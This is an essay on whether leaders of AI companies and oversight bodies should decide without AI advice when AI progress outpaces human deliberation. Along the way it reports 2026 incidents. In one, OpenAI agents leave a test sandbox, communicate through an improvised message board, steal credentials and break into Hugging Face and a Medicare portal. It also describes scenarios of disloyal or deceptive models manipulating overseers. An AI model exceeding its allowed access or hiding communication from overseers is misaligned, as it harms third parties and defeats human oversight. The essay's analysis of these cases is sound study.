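# Forgoing AI advice when AI developments outpace human deliberation

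## What it means to forgo AI advice, and when events outpace deliberation

Forgoing AI advice means choosing to make a decision without analysis, forecasts or recommendations from an artificial intelligence system. This choice matters most to the people who run AI companies, governments and oversight bodies. Many of their most serious decisions are about AI systems, and they can now get advice on those decisions from the same systems or closely related ones. AI may also develop faster than a board or ministry can deliberate.

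In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the chief executive of a leading AI company whose safety team tells her that the newest model behaves oddly in internal tests. The team can neither prove nor rule out that the model systematically deceives its testers. The team recommends halting capability work until the company has better interpretability tools, which let researchers examine what goes on inside a model. Two competitors are rumoured to be close to the same level and to have no plans to pause. Forethought sets no deadline, so this section adds one. The next training run starts in a few days, and the executive must decide before then whether to go on. Should she ask an AI system what to do?

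Forethought gave its version of the case to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and rated the answers "fairly bad". They were mostly detailed strategic analysis with a recommendation, and seldom addressed whether one person should decide such a matter alone. In its own model answer, Forethought raises the idea of a 90-day pause with stated criteria for resuming, suggests calling the rival chief executives directly, and asks what evidence would ever make this executive stop. A sensible board member could also offer all of this if there were time.

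### Advice, labour and monitoring

AI advice is analysis, forecasts or recommendations from an AI system that a human weighs before deciding. Someone who forgoes it decides "unaided", meaning without AI advice but possibly with human advisers and ordinary software such as spreadsheets. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives examples such as AI fact-checkers, forecasting systems and tools that search for agreements negotiators might miss.

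AI research labour is different from AI advice. At AI companies, agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) write code, launch experiments and look for bugs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts this work using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Advice on what to do next belongs mainly to the decide phase. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI reported that people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. An executive could therefore refuse all AI advice on such decisions without affecting most of the agents' work.

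A session that a company counts as coding can still include advice, though, if a researcher weighs and adopts the AI's suggestion. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers compared two successive models. For GPT-6 Astra, the staff who worked on pretraining (the first, broad stage of a model's training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

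Automatic monitoring differs from both. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, examined more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its online monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or over 20,000 in a month, according to 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Such a monitor stops actions without giving anyone an opinion to weigh, so a company that forgoes AI advice can keep using it. But if the same system writes an account of what the blocked agents were doing, and an executive reads it before making a decision, she is taking AI advice.

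AI's contribution to AI research has grown fast. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while Claude does most of the work, and 杨 adds that Claude ran none of the measured work with full autonomy. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the unassisted success rate of the company's agents at 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of that gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since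 October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability gains. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expects of future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones. An intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement, would go beyond anything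 in these figures.

### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

Handoff means letting AI systems make decisions themselves, or depending on them so much that humans could no longer stop them. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, distinguished these two kinds of handoff in a March 2026 draft titled *Types of Handoff to AIs*. In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. In a decision-handoff, people let AI systems decide, either openly or because the human who must approve each decision simply does what the AI recommends.

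People can hand off trust or decisions on a small scale. A programmer hands off trust when he lets Claude write most of a codebase, knowing that it could plant a security hole unnoticed. He hands off decisions when he stops choosing file structures and presses the tab key to accept whatever Claude proposes. Kokotajlo takes his large-scale examples from *AI 2027*. In September 2027 of that story, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 help run their developer's network security, advise its leaders on strategy and design their own successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, the company has already lost. In one of the story's two endings, by July 2028, an oversight committee approves without objection a treaty that its AI negotiated, because every time the committee objected before, the AI persuaded it that it was wrong.

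Kokotajlo compares the second situation to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. This comparison gives us a usable test for AI advice. A chief executive has handed off a decision, even if she still signs it, when an outsider could predict her choice from the AI's recommendation alone and knowing her own views wouldn't improve the prediction.

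Forgoing AI advice closes that route to decision-handoff but does very little about trust. An executive can make every decision unaided while AI agents write her company's code, guard its network and run its experiments. Those agents may be able to ruin her even if she never asks their advice. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect powerful actors to hand off trust too early, while the risk is still high, and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop after the human mostly slows things down. On that view, refusing advice while expanding AI labour could combine the disadvantages of both errors.

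One reader of the draft found the notion of a handoff hard to pin down, because a company's employees could wreck the company if they all decided to, yet nobody would say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. The draft treats both kinds of handoff as matters of degree, which weakens the objection but doesn't settle what counts as a handoff. By late November 2026 the argument was being called "Handoverism", and critics were accusing Anthropic of planning for it. The blogger thezvi replied in *AI #196* that the company had no plan at all.

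### Always, for some decisions, or for a time

A person or institution can forgo AI advice to three degrees. The strictest is never to take it, a simple rule but a burdensome one, since it rules out help with even trivial matters.

A narrower rule covers one class of decisions. The chief executive might refuse AI advice on whether to continue training any model whose honesty is in doubt, and accept it on everything else. Such a rule needs a boundary, and people will argue about where it lies, for example whether the class includes the safety team's budget. She might also forgo advice for a limited period, which needs an end date or a condition that ends it, such as the team explaining the odd behaviour. Consulting an older model instead of the suspect one may be wiser, but she would still be taking AI advice.

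In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a temporary rule of this kind, although it covers AI labour rather than advice. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter piece, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability work and safety work. The same objection applies to any rule for forgoing AI that has exceptions and lets the party it binds interpret them.

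### Hidden AI input

Suppose that a chief executive resolves to decide without AI advice, and her head of safety then hands her a brief he wrote with an AI system. The brief is still his if the system only corrected his grammar, but if it proposed the options and ranked the risks, she is weighing AI analysis with his name on it. Most drafts will fall somewhere in between, and the writer may not know where the judgement came from, as the OpenAI researcher's story about Codex suggests. A workable test is to ask him whether he can defend each judgement in the brief from evidence he has examined himself.

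The brief also relies on an AI-generated summary of the incident data. The summary counts as AI advice because choosing which of several thousand anomalies to mention is analysis, whereas ordinary software can count incidents by a fixed rule. Forgoing the summary is a greater loss than forgoing help with the prose. With 20,000 blocked actions a month, people working without AI would have to read a random sample of the raw records, and they would miss rare events.

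Then she calls an outside expert, who asked a chatbot the same question the previous evening and does not mention it. The executive believes she has kept her rule. But the rule was meant to keep machine error, or misdirection (advice systematically tilted towards some end other than her own), out of the decision, and the expert may have introduced either one. Calling more experts may make matters worse. If three of them privately consulted the same model and agree, she mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation.

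A decision-maker can therefore forgo AI advice in name only. She may obey the rule in good faith while AI judgement still reaches her through people and documents. A reader of Kokotajlo's draft gave the example of a president who makes all his own decisions, but from briefings that an AI prepared. He has arguably made an "epistemic handoff", which the reader thought looked a lot like decision-handoff in disguise.

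An executive who forgoes AI advice may still receive it through briefs that staff prepared with AI. No direct measurement shows how likely this is inside an AI company, but usage figures suggest that it is likely. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are coding tools, and briefing an executive is a different job, but people who value a tool that highly are unlikely to stop using it unprompted when a brief is due. Forgoing AI advice therefore takes a whole organisation, because staff must disclose where AI shaped their work and someone must have read at least some of the raw records, both of which take time.

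### Decision windows and backlogs

The decision window is the time between when a decision is needed and when it would no longer make a difference. Deliberation time is how long a person or body needs to understand the question, weigh the options and choose one. Events outpace deliberation when deliberation time is longer than the decision window.

The window for a decision is often less definite than it feels. Once the training run starts, the executive can no longer prevent it but can still stop it. Pressure from rivals usually builds over months. Citing the news agency AFP, Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Anthropic puts its lead over the big Chinese developers at six to twelve months. A deadline of days more likely comes from a launch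 schedule or a spreading incident. But if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as 80,000 Hours considers possible, decisions that used to take years might have to be made within months.

Forgoing AI advice is viable when three things hold:

1. The decision falls inside its window.
2. The decision-maker's error rate is tolerable, given the stakes.
3. Faster rivals do not displace the decision-maker.

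The executive can usually meet the first condition by hurrying, but at the expense of the second. How much error is tolerable depends on whether a needless pause is worse than a run that should never have started, and on how often she would be wrong with AI advice. That advice would introduce errors of its own, including over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. The third condition can fail even if she decides promptly and well. Forethought notes that if AI speeds up events, those who rely more on AI advice may be more successful and gain outsized influence, and more careful people may then be left with less and less to decide.

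A steady stream of questions strains the first condition more than any single emergency does. If an oversight body can settle two questions a month but receives three, the backlog grows by one a month, so after *t* months *t* questions are waiting. If the body takes them in order, a new question waits *t*/2 months. After a year, the backlog is twelve questions and the wait is six months. If each question must be settled within three months, then from about the sixth month on, every new question expires before the body reaches it.

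The body can stop keeping a queue and decide only the two most important questions each month. Its decisions are then timely, but a third of all questions are settled by default. A weekend of overtime clears the backlog once, but it then grows again at the same rate. To keep up with every question, the body needs either fewer questions or less deliberation time for each.

AI advice promises the latter, but people still have to check it. As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review of that code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit how much faster the whole can get. For the oversight body, the slow part would be checking the advice. If that takes as long as thinking the question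 through, the body still settles only two questions a month.

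## The argument that unaided humans will be too slow

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine because they are slower than it is. They can in theory always criticise what it does, he wrote, but their criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". His evidence was the draughts programs of the day. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could beat the people who had written them, and those people could no longer follow many of the steps in how the programs chose a move.

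Wiener illustrated the point with several examples, which describe different problems. A driver sees a wall but hits it before he can brake. The owner of a bottle factory running at maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. A sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom is flooding the house, has to search his master's library for the spell that stops it and may drown before he finds it. Only the apprentice needs advice. The driver needs better brakes, and the factory owner needs a stock report, which ordinary software can produce.

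Decision-makers who face fast-moving AI are often in the apprentice's position: they know that they must act but need time to work out how. The argument that they will need AI advice has five premises:

1. AI speeds up events.
2. Decision windows shrink as events speed up.
3. Human deliberation does not speed up.
4. AI advice shortens deliberation enough to fit the shorter windows.
5. Nothing else would.

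If all five claims are true, people who forgo AI advice will settle serious questions too late or badly. Wiener, however, concluded from human slowness that our understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, which is closer to an argument for slower machines than for faster advisers.

### A missile crisis in 31 hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask the reader to imagine that the events of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear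 torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Taken literally, the example doesn't show that people would be too slow. If everything ran ten times as fast, including human thought, Kennedy could do as much thinking in his 20 minutes as he otherwise could in 3 hours and 20 minutes, and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and offer a second version, in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. People then have less time to understand each development but are under just as much pressure to respond to it.

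They expect an acceleration on this scale because the supply of research effort is growing. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated in March 2025 that the amount of research-relevant work AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability fell tenfold each year while the computing power available for running models rose 2.5-fold. This growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of research. They expect AI systems to collectively match human researchers within two decades, and perhaps within one. Total research effort would then start to grow at something like the AI rate.

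They calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it reaches human level, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That is about a thousand times the higher requirement, but the scenario depends on AI first reaching human level across nearly all research work.

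### Two feedback loops and a shortage of people

AI safety researchers describe the same problem in terms of two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more powerful. In the safety loop, they speed up research on keeping those systems under control, along with the testing, forecasting and coordination that safety requires. A developer is in danger once its most powerful system is more capable than it knows how to make safe. If AI systems do the capability research while people alone do the safety research, safety research is limited to human speed and falls behind. The developer must then hold capability back or hope that safety turns out to be easy.

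A developer that forgoes AI advice can still use AI labour on safety, so the loops bear on advice only when someone has to judge whether a new system lies within the safe range. If AI systems did most of the safety research, that person has to base the judgment mostly on the AI systems' findings.

In 2026 some researchers estimated the shortage of people. They imagine a well-meaning AI company with a lead of one to twelve months, and a reckless rival that may be three months from runaway self-improvement. To cope, the company needs a great deal of conceptual work, which no experiment or proof can settle, such as judging whether the overall case for a system's safety is sound. If this work amounts to 25 to 125 years of ordinary intellectual progress, finishing it in three months requires a speed-up of 100 to 500 times, which no company can achieve by hiring.

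By the same estimate, AI systems could be fast enough. They might think 50 times as fast as people, having 100,000 workers instead of 1,000 might speed up the work by another factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock might add a further factor of three. Together, that would make them at least 1,500 times as fast. These figures are all guesses, and the people who offer them admit that the conclusion depends heavily on unknowns.

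Even if the guesses are right, they do not support taking AI advice. The same researchers estimate that people who check AI work with good tools might work ten times faster, but probably not a hundred times, because understanding conceptual work well enough to check it takes about as long as doing it. They conclude that the company should hand off most strategic questions to AI systems and defer to their answers without waiting to check them. They think it should do this early, while the models are still too weak to be good at deceiving their developers. But if the workload is 100 times too large for humans, advice that humans weigh before deciding would also be too slow.

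### Does AI speed up events?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products are separate stages, each limited in how fast it can go. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

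Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that doesn't help doctors who haven't yet noticed the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor think hospitals and regulators are right to be slow because of such failures, and would stay slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends this argument to AI that improves itself. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

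The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that diffusion is slow but complains that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact while denying that they do. For decisions about AI itself, it matters more where the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly in deployment. A sepsis tool can't harm patients until a hospital adopts it, so slow adoption protects them. But an AI company can start a training run without anyone outside the company adopting anything, and several of the incidents of 2026 began in tests or training, before any release.

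Slow diffusion doesn't guarantee much warning, either. Most observers didn't foresee how common AI companions would become, or that flattering chatbots would harm some users. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor infer from cases like these that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can predict. A ministry could therefore have little time to decide even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did.

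A separate dispute concerns the pace of AI research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what it would take for AI to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of given ability. The term *e* is the proportional gain in research effort when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The term *c* is the number of points models gain when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

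Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. Based on data from past models, *c* is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if *e* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra index point must make research more than about 15% more productive.

No study measures *e* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. The product in the formula is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining loop requires. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

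They also expect the return to rise. In a comparison of AI research decisions in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Forecasters are divided. In August 2025, the median expert put the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) put it at 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%.

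Even a strong loop may run only for a while. Suppose that training a model requires two processes and that AI helps to improve only one of them. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂,

where *A*₂ is the efficiency of the process that AI improves. However large *A*₂ becomes, *A* can never exceed *A*₁, and progress stalls once the neglected process accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues also think it plausible that acceleration will stay concentrated in work whose results are easy to verify, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields move sluggishly.

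Anthropic's assessments fit this picture of a loop that is strengthening but incomplete. In its July 2026 system card (a developer's published safety assessment) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic's November declaration about its research threshold concerned future models, so it doesn't contradict the July finding. The growing share of research that Claude "leads" doesn't show that the loop is complete, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, AI can take a larger part in research without each round of improvements adding to the capacity for the next.

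The argument from slowness can still hold without a self-sustaining loop, because a steady pace can outrun deliberation if it is fast enough. If decision windows shrank in proportion to the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a three-month window would become about seven weeks. Tenfold acceleration would reduce it to nine days. The evidence so far supports something close to the seven-week figure, and only for decisions that depend on how fast AI capabilities grow.

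### Which windows shrink

The missile crisis is a poor guide to how faster technology affects the time leaders have to decide. Soviet crews had to finish the launch sites, ships had to cross an ocean, and Khrushchev had to read letters, consult his colleagues and write replies. Better technology would have sped up some of this, but an adversary who deliberates at human speed also gives the other side time to think.

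People have less time to decide when their deadlines depend on how fast AI works. The time left before a group of misbehaving agents reaches another company's servers depends on the agents' speed, and the time left before a rival releases a stronger model depends increasingly on how much of the rival's research AI does. Elections, court hearings and treaty conferences still move at human speed. But MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to accelerate unevenly, much more in mathematics and computer science than in fields such as drug development, where researchers must wait for experiments. A regulator of AI companies might therefore lose most of its decision time while a medicines regulator keeps most of its time.

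Faster developments can also overwhelm people by raising more questions, even if each question stays open as long as before. If an oversight body can settle two questions a month and the number it faces rises from three a month to 30, it can settle only one in fifteen. For bodies with a broad remit, this may well be a more common problem than questions closing sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to this point when they write of hard-to-reverse decisions arriving "in rapid succession".

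### How far people can hurry

Robert Kennedy thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been worse, but he did not claim it would have been impossible. People can nearly always decide by a deadline, if only by taking the first option that seems tolerable, so hurrying usually lowers the quality of the decision rather than preventing one.

They can also save a lot of time without thinking faster. Much of what an institution calls deliberation is waiting for the next board meeting, a quorum, or a signature from someone on leave. A board that normally meets every quarter can meet by telephone tomorrow. People also need less time to decide an urgent question if they have already studied it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that how well leaders keep up during an intelligence explosion could depend greatly on whether they have already learned the background.

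However, an institution can save time in these ways only once. After it has eliminated the waiting and trained its members, the remaining work is reading, arguing and judging, which are limited by the speed of human thought. Some delays also serve a purpose. Negotiators may need years to agree on a treaty because each government has to persuade its own public, and the treaty may not hold if a government skips this step.

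Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with almost all of this, since the slowness of people and organisations is central to their own argument. They expect slow institutions to slow AI down, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse expect events to overtake those institutions. Each side is probably right about some decisions. Institutions slow down whatever has to pass through them, such as the sale of a medical device, but have little effect on what a company does inside its own data centre.

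### How much time advice saves

AI advice may not shorten deliberation enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue that unaided humans will be too slow, think superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but they still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit how fast anyone can make good decisions.

Simple arithmetic shows how tight this limit is. Let *f* be the share of a decision process that AI advice speeds up, and *k* the factor by which it speeds up that share. The rest of the process, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The process as a whole then runs faster by

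total speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Amdahl's law limits how much AI advice can speed up a process when people still do part of the work themselves. Suppose a process takes 13 days, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and AI advice makes 60% of it 20 times as fast (the 60% and the 20 are invented for illustration). The process then takes 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43 of the original time, so it runs about 2.3 times as fast and takes 5.6 days. If events moved ten times as fast, only 1.3 days would be available. Better AI would hardly help, since even instant advice would leave the 40% that people do themselves, which takes 5.2 days.

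The table gives the length of the same 13-day process for other invented values.

| Share of the process that advice speeds up | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.8 days | 5.6 days | 5.2 days |
| 80% | 4.7 days | 3.1 days | 2.6 days |
| 95% | 3.1 days | 1.3 days | 0.7 days |

To keep up with a tenfold acceleration, advice that is 20 times as fast would have to take over about 95% of the process, cutting the human part from 5.2 days to less than 16 hours. People with that little time could read and approve a recommendation, but they could rarely form their own view, so they would in effect have handed over the decision. Wiener gave an ancient example of this, arguing that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have controlled his master's actions rather than obeyed him.

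AI advice helps much more when events speed up only moderately. Suppose a body could just keep pace with events before they accelerated. If AI advice makes it 2.3 times as fast, it stays on time unless events speed up by more than that. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times, a 13-day window shrinks to 6.8 days. The aided body needs 5.6 days and is in time, while an unaided body that does nothing else to hurry takes 13 days and is late. But if the aided body's members spend two more days checking what the AI told them, they need 7.6 days and also miss the window.

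The share *f* also varies widely between decisions. Sifting thousands of incident records is nearly all analysis, and AI can do most of it. Persuading two rival chief executives to pause together mostly requires conversations between people who don't trust each other, and no adviser can have those conversations for them.

### Whether anything else would help

Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. No human trader could have deliberated in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the crash led to new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. A halt stops the process people have to decide about, so they can deliberate at their normal speed.

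AI advice is therefore not the only remedy when someone has the power to pause events. In AI development, the nearest equivalents to a pause are slowing the pace of development and making decisions in advance, and both depend heavily on what rivals do. Political resistance can also slow events, even when nobody intends it to. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

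Forgoing AI advice makes people too slow only when AI developments set the deadline, nobody can postpone it, analysis takes up most of the deliberation time, and events have sped up by a factor of perhaps two or three. People can keep up with a much smaller acceleration by cutting out the time they spend waiting, while a much larger one will make them late even with advice, unless they let the AI decide.

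The chief executive whose training run starts in a few days may face such a decision. Suppose her safety team would need three weeks to read all the records of the model's odd behaviour, and an AI system could sift them in an afternoon. Her board's debate, her calls to rivals and her own judgement of the risk would take the same time either way. If she can postpone the run by three weeks, forgoing AI advice only causes that delay. If she can't, forgoing it means deciding based on whatever records her team has had time to read.

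## Where the time went in the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI had to respond to several incidents in which its own agents reached systems they were supposed to stay out of. Three of them have enough public dates to test whether people really were too slow, and at what. A response has four stages:

1. Noticing: someone who could respond sees a sign that something is wrong.
2. Understanding: people work out what happened, who is responsible and how serious it is.
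3. Deciding: they choose what to do.
4. Acting: they do it, which includes telling whoever was harmed.

AI advice mainly helps people understand and decide, so it would have saved little time if most of the delay lay in noticing the incidents and disclosing them. That description fits one of the three cases but not the best documented one. All three involve a single company, and most of the internal dates come from that company's own reports.

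### Forty-six days of warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for those of the training pause, which come from *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

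| Date (2026) | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Noticing |
| 27 June | A monitoring alarm goes off; on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop | Noticing, understanding, deciding |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents control an internal software store, and take it offline | All four |
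| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Deciding |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it | |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI | Noticing |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test | Understanding, deciding, acting |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | Acting |
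| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and stops training it | Deciding, acting |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | Acting |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | Understanding |

Counting from the break-in, most of the delay was in noticing it, which took just over eight days. Understanding who was responsible took at most another day and a half. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving in the same way 46 days before the break-in.

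On 27 June the on-call staff quickly traced the alarm to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the software store as both a message board and a route into the network, and advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant that the agents were communicating. They fixed the security hole they had found, and testing resumed two days later.

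OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the June alarm and the break-in, which is a long time to decide whether to pause one test. They misjudged what they saw, and the information did not reach the colleagues who needed it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It is harder to establish why staff underrated the warnings, because the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, had no mandate to assess OpenAI's own response. They looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

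### After the alarm of 19 July

People acted more slowly than the agents after the last alarm, which went off at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Within four hours the agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys and taken control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, but its responders did not remove the administrator accounts the agents had created until the first hours of 20 July, about half a day after the alarm. The time for deciding how to protect Hugging Face had ended almost a week earlier, on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

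OpenAI and Hugging Face had to talk to each other to work out that they were dealing with the same incident. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it got in touch again because its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If it already had that name on 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports a gap of about ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation, but OpenAI knew of the connection for only the last day or so.

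OpenAI decided quickly after that, blocking ExploitGym on 20 July and stopping all training and use of the main model involved by 25 July. The METR and Redwood investigators arrived on 29 July, so OpenAI had shut the model down before they read any transcripts. Stopping a model takes much less understanding than explaining its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that its models were resorting to improper strategies to solve hard tasks.

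That fuller explanation took 37 days from 20 July to publication. OpenAI needed it for a separate decision about what to change before training resumed. It gave itself time by pausing reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on models it intended to release. If the two-week pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it had begun by 4 August. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

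The chief executive with a suspect model and a training run due in a few days could do the same if she controls the start date. OpenAI said its pause caused significant cost and delay to its frontier research.

### The Medicare portal and the escape of 20 September

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Noticing took between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August the company found out, and the remaining stages took between 10 and 40. The guess about noticing and disclosing fits this case well, since more than half of the 84 days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to deliberate about.

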